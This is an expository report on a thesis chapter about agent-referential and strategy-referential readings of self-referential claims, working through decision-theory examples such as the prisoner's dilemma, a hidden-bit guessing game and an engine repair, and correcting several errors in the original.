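# Agent-referential and strategy-referential readings of claims about one's own strategy

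## The question and the model of choice behind it

In decision theory, the wording of the claim "your opponent will play the same strategy as you" allows two readings, which can lead the hearer to different choices. Suppose each player can cooperate or defect, and the hearer intends to defect but first considers cooperating. On the agent-referential reading, the claim applies to whichever strategy the hearer is considering, so if the hearer cooperated, the opponent would too. On the strategy-referential reading, the claim refers to the strategy the hearer in fact chooses, which is defection, so the opponent would still defect even if the hearer cooperated. Both readings imply that the two strategies will in fact match. They differ only about what would happen if the hearer chose differently.

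The distinction and both names come from the third chapter of Michael Dennis's Berkeley doctoral thesis in computer science, *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims* (2023). Dennis calls a claim self-referential if its truth depends on both the agent's strategy and the world. Most of his examples are ordinary remarks, such as "you will not make that jump" or "you are unlikely to make money on the stock market".

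### Actions, worlds and beliefs

A decision problem in Dennis's model consists of a finite set A of actions, a finite set Θ of possible values for a parameter the agent does not know, and a utility function U, which assigns a number U(a, θ) to each action a and value θ. In one of his smallest examples, "guess the bit", the parameter is a hidden bit, the actions are the guesses 0 and 1, and the agent gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

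The agent may randomise. A strategy σ is a probability distribution over actions, and Σ is the set of all strategies. A world w is a probability distribution over the parameters, and W is the set of all worlds. U(σ, w) then stands for the expected utility when σ supplies the action and w supplies the parameter. If the agent guesses 0 with probability p, and the bit is 0 with probability q, this comes to

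U(σ, w) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Dennis treats each world as a probability distribution over parameters and has the agent assign probabilities to worlds, because an agent can be unsure in two ways. It can be certain that a fair coin settled the bit, which is a single world with q = 1/2. Or it can be certain that no chance was involved and give equal probability to the world where the bit is definitely 0 and the world where it is definitely 1. Every strategy has an expected utility of 1/2 in both cases, so the difference does not affect the choice. It does affect which claims are true, since "chance settled the bit" is true only in the first case.

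In most Bayesian models the agent has one such set of probabilities, whatever it goes on to do. Dennis drops that assumption, because a claim about the agent's own strategy can turn the strategy into information about the world. The agent's belief B is a function: for every strategy σ, B(σ) gives the probabilities of the various worlds on the supposition that the agent plays σ. One could try to derive these from a joint distribution over strategies and worlds, but the usual formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of σ, and for a strategy the agent is sure not to play that means dividing by zero. Dennis specifies the conditional beliefs directly for this reason, and requires them to agree with the joint distribution wherever it does give an answer. (He writes B as a function from strategies to single worlds. His own formulas need a distribution over worlds, so the correct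 form is B: Σ → Δ(W), where Δ(W) is the set of probability distributions over W.)

A best response to a belief is a strategy with the highest expected utility given that belief:

BR(B) = argmax over σ in Σ of U(σ, B(σ)),

where U(σ, B(σ)) is the average of U(σ, w) over the worlds in B(σ). The strategy σ appears twice in this expression, once as the thing the agent does and once as evidence about the world it is in. Much of what follows turns on that second appearance.

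Several strategies can tie for best, so the model also needs a rule for picking one. This rule, which Dennis calls "opt", takes a belief B and returns a single strategy, opt(B). The agent counts as optimal if opt(B) is a best response to B for every belief B. Two optimal agents with identical beliefs can behave differently if they break ties differently.

### Claims about the agent's own strategy

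Formally, a self-referential claim is the set F of strategy-world pairs for which it is true. In the claim about the opponent, the unknown parameter is the opponent's action, so a world is a distribution over the opponent's actions, which is the same kind of object as a strategy. The claim is then the set of all pairs (σ, w) with σ = w. An ordinary empirical claim, such as the claim that gravity accelerates falling objects at between 9 and 10 metres per second squared, can also be written as a set of pairs, but it is true in the same worlds for every strategy.

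An agent that accepts a claim updates by Bayes' rule, discarding the worlds that the claim excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Since B has a separate entry for each strategy, the agent has to do this once for every strategy it considers. The two readings differ on which worlds it should discard each time.

A claim about someone's strategy can also refer to either the strategy they had before hearing it or the one they adopt afterward. Suppose a trader has a plan for the stock market and a friend remarks, "your strategy will lose money." If the remark concerned only the plan the trader had before hearing it, the trader could switch to the next-best plan and expect that one to make a profit. The friend would have been right, but the trader would be as overconfident as before. Dennis gives a similar example of a driver who hopes to repair a broken-down engine and moves from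 one doomed repair to the next. He argues that people normally mean such a remark to hold even after the hearer has taken it into account.

This can make the reasoning circular, because the trader's beliefs determine the strategy, the strategy determines which worlds make the claim true, and those worlds determine the beliefs. The circle arises on the strategy-referential reading, where the trader has to know the final choice to interpret the claim that should inform that choice. The agent-referential reading avoids the circle because the trader can work out what the claim would imply for each plan separately and then choose.

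Dennis handles this circularity by looking for a fixed point, a strategy and a belief that support each other. The strategy σ must be a best response to the belief, and the belief must satisfy the claim for that strategy by giving probability 1 to worlds w such that (σ, w) is in F. "Guess the bit" shows how this works with the claim "the world is one of the worst for your strategy". An agent that plans to guess 0 must conclude that the bit is 1, and would then rather guess 1. The same problem arises in reverse if it plans to guess 1, so neither plan is part of a fixed point. If the agent instead guesses 0 and 1 with equal probability, its expected utility is 1/2 in every world, so every world is one of the worst for it, including the world where a fair coin settles the bit. In that world every strategy earns 1/2, so guessing at random is a best response and forms a fixed point with the belief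 that a fair coin settles the bit.

Equilibria in game theory work in the same way, since each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a related difficulty. Paradoxes of self-reference, such as the liar's "this sentence is false", make it impossible in a certain sense for an agent's model of the world to be fully accurate. The overview presents equilibria as game theory's answer, but adds that the difficulty then returns in another form. Dennis's fixed points have their own complications, since some claims have no fixed point, others have several, and an agent may be unable to reach the one that exists.

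### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory tells an agent to judge each option by what the world is probably like given that the agent takes it. Suppose someone who has studied the agent sets the bit in advance. When the agent guesses 0, the bit is 0 with probability 65%, and when it guesses 1, the bit is 1 with probability 70%. The agent has a six in seven chance (about 86%) of guessing 0, so the overall probability that the bit is 0 is exactly 60%. Between the two definite guesses, an evidential agent picks 1 because that guess is more likely to be right.

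Causal decision theory tells an agent to judge each option by the effects of taking it. In the illustration, the bit was set before the agent guessed, so the guess cannot change it. A causal agent therefore uses the overall probability for both options. It expects a guess of 0 to be right 60% of the time and a guess of 1 to be right 40% of the time, so it picks 0. The two theories usually agree. The standard cases where they disagree, which philosophers have debated for decades, involve a common cause behind the agent's choice and the state of the world. For example, the agent may play against an exact copy of itself or against a predictor that has simulated it.

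Dennis models both kinds of agent with the same decision rule, maximising U(σ, B(σ)), and places the difference between them in their beliefs B. In a causal agent's B, a strategy is evidence about a parameter only to the extent that intervening on the strategy would change that parameter. In the illustration, the evidential agent's B gives the bit a 65% probability of being 0 after a guess of 0 and a 30% probability after a guess of 1. The causal agent's B gives 60% after either guess. The evidential agent therefore guesses 1, and the causal agent guesses 0.

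Dennis concedes that this is an unusual way to describe a causal agent. On learning that it had guessed 0, such an agent would infer 65%, not 60%. B here contains the probabilities the agent uses to evaluate its options, which can differ from what it would conclude from observing its own choice. For the same reason, he calls the agent "optimal" rather than "rational", which might suggest that its beliefs are themselves correct. Dennis regards the agent-referential reading as the analogue of evidential decision theory and the strategy-referential reading as the analogue of causal decision theory. Describing the agent this way lets him express both as ways of updating B, while keeping the rule for choosing the same.

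### Why a designer would want such claims

The thesis as a whole is about specification, the work of turning a vague real-world task into an explicit problem that a computer can solve. Dennis compares it to JPEG compression because a designer cannot write down everything about the task, so a good specification leaves out what matters least. His interest in self-referential claims comes from cases where the designer knows a system will fail at something but cannot explain why, or could do so only at great length.

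The stock market is his main example. A designer may be sure that a system with roughly the knowledge of a retail trader will not make money. In the standard Bayesian framework the designer can give the system beliefs about the market, but the system works out its own prospects from those beliefs. To make it pessimistic, the designer has to describe a market in which all its schemes fail. Telling it that nobody can reliably make money would be enough, but that is false, because some better-informed traders do. The accurate statement covers only agents with abilities like this system's, which makes it self-referential. If the designer can assert it directly, the system can infer that something in its model is wrong, because the model predicts a profit that will not happen.

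Engineers often build a system to do as well as possible in the worst case. This method also fits the pattern, since Dennis reads it as the claim that the world is one of the worst for the system's policy (the usual word for a strategy in machine learning). In chess, a designer who writes down a simple model of the opponent will get a program that only needs to beat a weak player, while preparing for the strongest possible opponent takes one line to specify and works well against everybody. Dennis concludes that a Bayesian designer may do best by building an agent that is not Bayesian in the standard sense.

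Dennis also suggests uses in AI safety. A designer might give a system the belief "I am unlikely to be correct when I ignore direct commands", or the belief that it probably picked the wrong goal wherever its training left the goal ambiguous. Dennis says that someone would still have to build a system that acts well on such beliefs. Chapter 3 contains no experiments. It supports the claim that designers need self-referential claims with examples like the stock market and the engine. These make it plausible that a direct claim is much shorter than the alternative, but they do not measure how much shorter.

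The chapter seems to have received little attention. A limited search, by the thesis's title and the names of the two readings, found no journal or conference version, no work citing the chapter and no published criticism. Such work may exist, since the search did not cover citation indexes or Dennis's own list of publications. The next chapter of the thesis, on generating training environments automatically, is better known, since Dennis and his co-authors had presented that research at a major machine-learning conference in 2020. Dennis later joined Google DeepMind, and his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists decision theory and the study of problem specifications among his current interests. This search found no record of anyone checking the chapter's results apart from the four members of his thesis committee, and several of its worked examples contain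 errors that change the answer.

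## The two readings in the prisoner's dilemma

An agent that hears a self-referential claim has to decide which strategy to check against it. Suppose the agent is considering a strategy σ but will end up choosing opt(B′), where B′ is its belief after it has accepted the claim. On the agent-referential reading, the agent keeps a world w if the claim is true of σ in that world. On the strategy-referential reading, it keeps w if the claim is true of opt(B′), whatever σ happens to be. Dennis writes the two versions of a claim F as

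Fᴬ = {(σ, w) : (σ, w) ∈ F}

Fˢ = {(σ, w) : (opt(B′), w) ∈ F}.

Fᴬ is the same as F. Membership in Fˢ does not depend on the strategy under consideration, so if Fˢ contains a world paired with one strategy, it contains that world paired with every strategy.

### The two updates

Let F(σ) be the set of worlds in which the claim is true of σ. Write P for the agent's probabilities before the claim and P′ for its probabilities afterward. On the agent-referential reading, Bayes' rule gives

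P′(w | σ) = P(w | σ) / P(F(σ) | σ)

for every world w in F(σ), and zero for every other world. Nothing in this formula depends on the agent's final choice.

On the strategy-referential reading, the formula is

P′(w | σ) = P(w | σ) / P(F(opt(B′)) | σ)

for every world w in F(opt(B′)), and zero for every other world. Here the agent discards the same worlds for every strategy it considers. (Its beliefs can still differ from one strategy to another, but only if they already differed before the claim.) B′ now appears on both sides of the equation, which is the circularity described in the previous section, so the agent has to look for a fixed point.

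### Payoffs and results

Dennis applies both updates to a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for the agent:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gains the agent 1 whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's defection costs the agent 2. If the agent defects with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the agent's expected utility is

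U = 2 + p − 2q.

Dennis leaves out the constant 2 in his worked equations and in the utilities he attaches to his causal graphs. This does not change which strategy is best, but it makes the payoffs wrong. Adding the constant back makes them match the table.

Suppose first that an agent can only cooperate or defect outright. Before hearing the claim, it thinks the opponent has a 70% chance of cooperating, whatever the agent itself does. (The 70% is this report's example; Dennis does not specify a prior.) The agent then hears the claim that the opponent will play the same strategy as it does. The next table gives the expected utility of each option before the claim and after each kind of update.

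| Option considered | Before the claim | Agent-referential | Strategy-referential, if it will cooperate | Strategy-referential, if it will defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 2.4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

On the agent-referential reading, when the agent considers cooperating, it discards the world where the opponent defects, and when it considers defecting, it discards the world where the opponent cooperates. Cooperating then yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

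The strategy-referential reading needs two columns because the update depends on the final choice. If the agent assumes it will cooperate, it must believe that the opponent cooperates, and then defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. An agent with that belief would defect, which contradicts the assumption. If the agent assumes it will defect, it must believe that the opponent defects, and then cooperating would earn 0 instead of 1. It would therefore defect, which agrees with the assumption. Neither calculation uses the 70% prior, so any other prior strictly between 0 and 100% would lead to the same choices.

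Allowing the agent to randomise does not rescue cooperation on the strategy-referential reading. Let p* be the probability with which the agent will in fact defect. The claim implies q = p*, so a strategy that defects with probability p is worth

2 + p − 2p*.

The agent compares values of p while p* stays the same, so it always does best with p = 1. The only fixed point is therefore p* = 1, where the agent defects for certain and gets 1. If it planned to toss a fair coin, for example, it would have to believe that the opponent was tossing one too. The coin toss would then be worth 1.5 and certain defection 2, so the agent would abandon the plan.

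On the agent-referential reading, q changes along with p. Every strategy is then worth

2 + p − 2p = 2 − p,

and the best choice is p = 0, which is worth 2. The p that adds to the agent's payoff in this formula also brings a more hostile opponent.

Bayes' rule can fail for randomised strategies because it divides by the prior probability of the worlds that the claim allows. Here the claim allows only one world for each strategy. The possible values of p form a continuum, but a probability distribution can give positive probability to only countably many worlds. If the agent starts with the same prior for every strategy, the rule therefore divides by zero for most strategies. Dennis goes directly to the belief that satisfies the claim, which puts all the probability on the matching world. That is the natural way to extend the two-option case, but it requires an assumption beyond Bayes' rule.

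### A copied program and a chalkboard

Each reading is reasonable in some situations, and Dennis gives a story for each. In one story, the opponent is an exact copy of the agent and makes its decisions with the same program. If the agent were the kind of program that cooperates, its copy would be too, so it makes sense to apply the claim to whichever strategy the agent considers.

In the other story, the opponent is a strategy that somebody wrote on a chalkboard long ago, perhaps after tossing a coin. Someone who has seen the board tells the agent that the strategy on it is the agent's own. The match is a coincidence, and the writing would not change if the agent chose differently, so it makes sense to apply the claim only to the strategy the agent actually chooses.

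Dennis draws a causal graph for each story, with arrows from causes to effects. For the copied program, two chains of arrows start from the agent's source code. One goes to the agent's decision rule, then to its strategy and then to its utility. The other goes to the opponent's strategy, which plays the role of the world in this problem, and then to the agent's utility. The source code is therefore a common cause of both players' strategies. Dennis gives equal probability to a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. Someone who learns that the agent cooperates therefore knows which program is running and can be certain that the opponent cooperates too.

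The chalkboard graph has no source code at the top. An arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to its strategy, and both the agent's strategy and the opponent's have arrows to the utility. Once the agent has accepted the claim and found the fixed point, both players defect with probability 1. Before anyone describes the board to the agent, a board filled in by coin toss is equally likely to show either strategy. Nothing links the agent's strategy to the board, so the opponent would still defect if the agent cooperated, as the strategy-referential reading implies.

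### Why outcomes cannot decide between the readings

If the agent will choose the strategy it is considering, σ equals opt(B′) and the two definitions impose the same condition. The readings differ only for strategies that the agent considers but does not choose, and nobody observes the results of those strategies.

Each reading can be combined with each story to see what would happen if the agent had the wrong one. Dennis does not make this comparison, but it follows from his payoffs:

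| Agent's reading | Opponent | What both players do | Agent's payoff | Payoff had the agent chosen the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-referential | Copy | Cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Agent-referential | Chalkboard | Cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| Strategy-referential | Copy | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy-referential | Chalkboard | Defect | 1 | 0 |

The rows with a copy are based on the assumption that the copy would have changed its action too. The claim is true in all four cases, because the players' strategies match. Using the wrong reading for the story leaves the agent worse off by 1, but only the last column shows this loss.

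An observer can still infer from the agent's behaviour how it understood the claim, but not whether that understanding was right. An agent that cooperates after hearing the claim is probably using the agent-referential reading, and one that defects may be using the strategy-referential one. Repeated games would also help to identify the opponent, since a chalkboard is unlikely to match a varied series of choices by luck. Even then, the observer would need a view about what the mechanism behind the opponent's choices would have done if the agent had chosen differently.

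The table also does not show that the agent-referential reading is better. The agent gets 2 with it and only 1 without it, even against a chalkboard, but the two chalkboard rows involve different boards. The claim has to be true in both rows, so the cooperating agent faces a board with "cooperate" written on it, and the defecting agent faces one with "defect". The cooperating agent did not cause its board to have "cooperate" on it, and could have earned more against that board by defecting.

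### Descriptions that can change their reference

The same ambiguity arises with many ordinary descriptions. Richard Nixon won the American presidential election of 1968. If "the winner" refers to Nixon, even in imagined situations where he loses, then it is true that the winner might have lost. If it refers to whoever wins in the imagined situation, the claim is absurd, because nobody can both win and lose the same election.

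The philosopher Saul Kripke called an expression a rigid designator if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists. Names such as "Nixon" are his main examples. Adding "actually" to a description can have a similar effect, as in "the person who actually won might have lost".

The phrase "your strategy" is ambiguous in the same way as "the winner". On the strategy-referential reading, the claim means that the opponent will play the strategy the agent actually chooses, and "your strategy" still refers to that strategy when the agent imagines choosing another. On the agent-referential reading, it refers to whichever strategy the agent is imagining. Dennis does not make this comparison, which is only an illustration and leaves out the circularity. The election was over before anyone wondered how it might have gone, so "the winner" already had a referent, but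 the agent hears the claim before choosing, and its interpretation of the claim affects its choice.

Philosophers who discuss knowledge of the future have found a closely related problem. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* describes two Christmas presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains the year's most popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on one of them, and where you put it has no effect on who opens which present. A reliable oracle then tells you that the present you will put the sticker on contains the toy.

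Suppose the toy is in your present and you put the sticker there. What would have happened if you had put it on your sister's? One answer is that the oracle would have made the same prediction and still been right, so the toy would have been in your sister's present. The other is that the contents of the presents would have been the same, so the sticker would have been on the coal. Gallow thinks the first answer is tempting because people usually hold their causal past (whatever led up to the choice) fixed when they imagine choosing differently, and the oracle's statement is part of that past. But he points out that in this case your causal past also includes the choice itself, so you cannot hold all of it fixed. He thinks the second answer is the one that matters for rational choice. He credits the example's structure to the philosopher Roberts, who argues that putting the sticker on your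 own present is a rational way to get the toy.

Gallow does not use Dennis's terms, but the oracle's statement fits the definition of a self-referential claim. If you care only about getting the toy, then on the agent-referential reading you should put the sticker on your own present. On the strategy-referential reading, both definite choices are fixed points, because you believe the toy is in whichever present you will put the sticker on, and moving the sticker would gain you nothing. You would prefer the toy to be in your own present, but on this reading that gives you no reason to put the sticker there. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defection always gains 1, so there is only one fixed point.

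### Why the causal graph does not settle the matter

Dennis warns against choosing between the readings by whether the agent's strategy and the world have a common cause. The copied program and the chalkboard suggest such a rule, with the agent-referential reading used if there is a common cause and the strategy-referential reading if there is not. His counterexample is "Banana", a case from Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015), a philosophy paper that uses causal graphs to analyse decision problems. Dennis says "Banana" has the same causal model as the game against a copy, but that the agent-referential reading would be wrong there. He does not retell the case, and he leaves the question of which reading is correct to future work.

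Another case with a common cause shows how this can happen. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern imagines a world where smoking does not cause lung cancer, and the two are correlated only because a genetic condition promotes both. You would enjoy smoking but would hate to get cancer. Causal decision theorists say you should smoke, since smoking cannot give you the disease. Evidential decision theorists see a reason to abstain, because smoking is evidence that you will get it.

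Stern does not give numbers, but with suitable ones this is the same mathematical problem as the game against a copy. Suppose your utility starts at 2, smoking adds 1, and cancer subtracts 2. Suppose also that half the population has the condition, and that everyone who has it smokes and gets cancer, while no one else does either. Smoking then corresponds to defecting, cancer to the opponent's defection, and the condition to the source code. The arrows, probabilities and payoffs all match. The claim "you will get cancer if and only if you smoke" is true, and its agent-referential reading recommends abstaining for the same reason that it recommended cooperating.

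Someone could reasonably want to cooperate with a copy but smoke in Stern's example. To defend this, they would need a difference between the two cases that appears in neither the arrows nor the numbers. One candidate is that the source code makes the agent's decision, while the genetic condition only pushes the agent toward one option. That is a difference in what the common cause is, and both graphs represent the common cause with the same kind of node.

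The graph also leaves open how the agent should use it. In *Conditioning and Intervening*, Glymour and Meek argue that disputes between causal and evidential decision theorists depend on whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. In Stern's version, an intervention comes from outside the rest of the graph and is a separate cause of the agent's act. An intervention to smoke makes the person smoke regardless of their genes, so it is no evidence about whether they have the condition.

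The two procedures give different answers on Dennis's graph for the copied program. If the agent conditions on cooperating, it becomes certain that the opponent cooperates and expects a payoff of 2. If it conditions on defecting, it expects 1, so it cooperates. If it treats its options as interventions, the opponent is equally likely to run either program whatever the agent does. With q = 1/2, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2, so the agent defects. Dennis makes only the conditioning calculation, because he assumes that the agent reasons evidentially within the graph. His graph matches the agent-referential reading only on that assumption.

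The intervening agent also overestimates its payoff. It expects 2, but if both players run the same program, the opponent defects when the agent does, and the agent receives 1. The strategy-referential reading avoids this overestimate by requiring the agent's belief about its opponent to fit its final choice. Like the intervention, it recommends defecting, but it assigns that action the correct value of 1.

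According to Stern, Hitchcock holds that a causal model should make explicit both the causal structure of a decision and the question being asked about it. On that view, the copied-program graph describes the structure, but the modeller must still specify whether the question is what cooperation would indicate or what it would cause. Choosing the second, interventionist question may need its own defence. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, questions whether the theory of causal graphs gives people a reason to treat their interventions as no evidence about things they do not cause.

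For the rest of the chapter, Dennis sets aside cases where something earlier influences both the agent's strategy and the world. In the remaining examples, such as the friend with the broken engine, the strategy and the world start out independent, and the claim itself makes one informative about the other.

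## How a claim links a choice to the world

Two unrelated facts can become evidence about each other once someone learns about something they both cause. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* gives an example in which ear infections and throat infections occur independently, so a doctor learns nothing about someone's throat by examining their ears. But if that person is a patient at an ear, nose and throat clinic and their ears are healthy, they are more likely to have a throat infection, since they must have had some reason to go to the clinic.

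A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 10% of people have an ear infection, 10% independently have a throat infection, and people attend the clinic exactly when they have at least one of the two. Then 19% of people attend, and about 53% of them have a throat infection. That figure is 100% among patients without an ear infection and 10% among patients with one, the same as in the whole population.

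Attending the clinic is a collider, a variable with two or more causes. In a causal graph, the arrows from those causes meet at it. Researchers usually treat colliders as a source of error. According to *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a recent primer, a study can find a link between two things that does not exist in the wider population if admission to the study depends on both. A well-known example, which also appears in *A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems*, concerns film stars. If people become stars by being either talented enough or attractive enough, the less attractive stars will tend to be the better actors, even if talent and looks are unrelated among people in general. This link between talent and looks depends on a third variable, whether the person became a star.

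Dennis argues that a self-referential claim works in the same way. In the example of the friend with the broken-down car, whether he gets it running depends on which repair he tries and on what is wrong with the engine, and these two causes are unconnected beforehand. Someone then tells him that he won't be able to fix it. This is information about the result, which is a collider, so it connects the two causes. If he plans to drain water out of the fuel, he now has a reason to think that water in the fuel is not the problem.

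The choice between the two readings therefore matters even when nobody is playing against a twin or a predictor. Before the remark, the friend's plan is no evidence about the engine, and evidential and causal decision theory recommend the same choice. Afterward, his plan is evidence about the engine but cannot affect it, and in such cases the two theories can recommend different choices.

At the clinic, patients with an ear infection have healthier throats on average than patients without one, but catching an ear infection would not cure a sore throat. A patient who knows that her ears are healthy can infer that her throat is infected, and she should still believe this when she imagines having an ear infection too. On the strategy-referential reading, the friend reasons the same way. He draws a conclusion from his actual plan and keeps it when he imagines other plans. On the agent-referential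 reading, he draws a new conclusion for each plan he imagines.

### Guessing a bit in the worst world

Dennis first works through the effect in "guess the bit", where the agent earns 1 for matching a hidden bit and 0 otherwise. His causal model gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three decision rules: always guessing 0, always guessing 1, and guessing at random with equal odds. The bit is either definitely 0 or definitely 1, with a probability of 1/2 for each. It does not depend on the rule, so the six combinations of rule and bit are equally likely.

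The agent then hears the claim "the world is one of the worst for your policy". This rules out the two combinations in which a definite guess would be right. Both combinations with random guessing remain, because the two worlds are equally bad for that policy. That leaves four combinations, each with probability 1/4.

The claim alone gives no information about the bit, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But someone who also learns that the agent always guesses 0 can be certain that the bit is 1.

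The two readings differ on where this new connection lies. The table gives the probability that the bit is 0 after the agent accepts the claim, for each rule the agent might actually follow and each strategy it might be considering.

| Reading and actual rule | Considers guessing 0 | Considers guessing 1 | Considers guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-referential, any rule | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
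| Strategy-referential, always guesses 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy-referential, always guesses 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy-referential, guesses at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

On the agent-referential reading, the probability changes from column to column, so the world correlates with the strategy under consideration, whatever the agent's actual decision rule is. On the strategy-referential reading, the probability changes only from row to row, so the world correlates with the decision rule. Someone who is unsure how the agent makes decisions can then learn about the bit by finding out.

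For random guessing, the thesis mistakenly gives each world a probability of 1/3 under both readings. The probability should be 1/2, because Dennis lists only two worlds, they were equally likely to begin with, and the claim excludes neither. A probability of 1/3 would be correct if the model also had a third, equally likely world, such as one in which a fair coin settles the bit.

Only random guessing forms a fixed point with this claim, so two rows of the table describe agents that do not act on their own beliefs. The agent-referential reading also leads to random guessing, but by a different calculation. If the agent guesses 0 with probability p, then under the claim the agent faces whichever bit is worse for that p, and its expected utility is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is highest at p = 1/2. An engineer designing for the worst case maximises the same quantity.

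Both agents guess at random and expect to earn 1/2. The agent with the agent-referential belief thinks a definite guess of 0 would have earned nothing, while the agent with the strategy-referential belief thinks it would also have earned 1/2.

### An overconfident mechanic

The engine example applies the same mechanism to advice. An agent is driving to an event it does not want to miss when its car breaks down beside a scrapyard. The agent has time to try one repair with spare parts, or it can pay a mechanic who is certain to fix the car. The engine has exactly one fault, and the right repair always fixes it. The agent's prior probabilities are as follows.

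| Fault | Probability |
|---|---|
| Water in the fuel | 0.9 |
| Blocked air intake | 0.09 |
| Hole in a cylinder | 0.009 |
| Worn piston rings | 0.0009 |
| Bad spark plug | 0.00005 |
| Bad timing | 0.00005 |

A working engine is worth 25 and the mechanic costs 5, so paying the mechanic is worth 20. Trying a repair is worth 25 if it works and 0 if it fails, so its expected value is 25 times its probability of success, which beats paying only if that probability is above 20/25, or 80%. The agent is 90% sure that there is water in the fuel, so it expects 22.5 from draining the fuel and prefers that to the mechanic. The actual problem is the engine's timing, so the repair will fail and the agent will get nothing.

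Two slips in the thesis would change this example if read literally. At one point Dennis subtracts 2 for the mechanic instead of 5, though his total of 20 shows that he means 5. With 2, paying would be worth 23, the agent would need 92% confidence to try a repair, and without any advice it would pay the mechanic. In his equations for the engine, a fault persists if it was there at the start "or" the agent has not repaired it. This should be "and", because with "or" five of the six faults would be present after any single repair, so no repair could work.

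As in the stock market example, an adviser would struggle to correct the agent without mentioning its abilities. If the adviser explains why the current plan will fail, the agent will think of another.

Suppose the adviser says only that the agent's plan, as it stood before the remark, would have failed. The agent rules out water in the fuel and rescales the remaining prior probabilities, which raises the probability of a blocked air intake from 9% to 90%. It is now as confident about the second repair as it was about the first. The next table shows what happens if the adviser keeps correcting the agent.

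| Corrections so far | Most likely fault | Its probability | Value of the best repair | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Water in the fuel | 90% | 22.5 | Drains the fuel |
| One | Blocked air intake | 90% | 22.5 | Clears the intake |
| Two | Hole in a cylinder | 90% | 22.5 | Repairs the cylinder |
| Three | Worn piston rings | 90% | 22.5 | Replaces the rings |
| Four | Spark plug or timing | 50% each | 12.5 | Pays the mechanic |

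The first three corrections each produce a new repair plan, and only the fourth makes the agent pay.

The number of corrections depends on the probabilities, which Dennis chose to keep the arithmetic simple. A longer list of faults in the same proportions would need more corrections. An adviser who knew the fault could say "the timing is off", which is no longer than "you will not be able to fix it" and would earn the agent 25 instead of 20. So the six-fault model does not show that a self-referential claim is the most efficient advice. The self-referential claim has the advantage when the adviser knows that the agent will fail but not what is wrong, or when the explanation would be long.

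An agent can form a self-referential claim on its own, without hearing it from another person. Dennis suggests that a designer could build an agent that tracks its own stock market results and, after 100 failures in a row, believes it will fail again, even if it does not know why.

### One claim that covers every repair

Dennis then replaces the series of corrections with the single claim that the agent's chance of fixing the engine itself is at most one half. He uses the agent-referential reading because it does not require searching for fixed points.

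"Chance" here means the chance of success in a particular world, given the agent's strategy. Every world in the prior has one definite fault, so a definite repair has a chance of either 0 or 1. When the agent considers draining the fuel, the claim excludes the world with water in the fuel, so the repair is worth nothing. (Dennis says only that the probability of that fault is then at most one half, but Bayes' rule reduces it to zero.) The same happens with each of the other repairs. When the agent considers paying, it has no chance of fixing the engine itself, so the claim is true in every world and paying is still worth 20. Dennis concludes that the agent pays.

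Among definite actions, that is correct. But the thesis does not mention that the agent's beliefs are odd after it accepts the claim. The agent always expects some repair to work, but never the one it is considering. If it supposes that it pays, it keeps its original prior and is 90% sure that there is water in the fuel. If it supposes that it drains the fuel, it is certain that there is no water and 90% sure that the air intake is blocked. If it supposes that it clears the intake, it is about 99% sure that there is water in the fuel.

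Dennis writes that the claim lets the agent correct the underlying misconceptions itself. But in his model, the agent that pays has corrected nothing about engines. It has learned only to associate each repair with an engine that the repair would not fix, and that association is why it gets 20 instead of 0.

The association is also false when the real fault is the timing, because adjusting the timing would have worked. On the agent-referential reading, the claim implies that if the agent had adjusted the timing, something else would have been wrong with the engine. An adviser who knew the fault could not honestly assert the claim on this reading, even though it leads the agent to a good decision. On the strategy-referential reading, the claim is true because it applies only to what the agent actually does.

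### A plan that satisfies the claim by not trying

Dennis's conclusion fails once the agent can randomise. The following calculations use his definitions but do not appear in the thesis.

Suppose the agent plans to toss a coin, draining the fuel if it lands heads and paying the mechanic if it lands tails. If there is water in the fuel, the agent has a chance of exactly one half of fixing the engine itself. If anything else is wrong, it has no chance. The claim says "at most one half", so it is true of this plan in all six worlds, and the agent has no reason to change any of its probabilities. It still expects 22.5 from draining the fuel and 20 from paying, so the plan is worth

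½ × 22.5 + ½ × 20 = 21.25.

That is more than the 20 it gets by paying with certainty. The agent has made the claim true without learning anything from it. Someone who hears that they have at most a 50% chance of winning a race could do the same by tossing a coin to decide whether to enter.

No other plan does better than the coin toss. If no repair has a probability above one half, the agent keeps its prior, and its best option is to drain the fuel with probability one half. If some repair has a probability above one half, the claim excludes the fault that it would fix. That repair then earns nothing, and the plan's other options have a combined probability below one half and earn at most 25 each, so the plan's expected value is below 12.5. On the agent-referential reading, the agent therefore chooses the coin toss over the mechanic. Since the timing is the real fault, it will get 0 on heads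 and 20 on tails, an average of 10.

Dennis's model allows randomised strategies, and his fixed point in "guess the bit" depends on them, so he cannot rule out this plan by assuming that agents do not randomise.

Lowering the percentage does not remove the problem either. If the claim is that the chance is at most c, the agent can drain the fuel with probability c and pay otherwise. This plan is worth 20 + 2.5c, which is more than 20 for any c above zero. With a limit of 10%, for example, the plan is worth 20.25.

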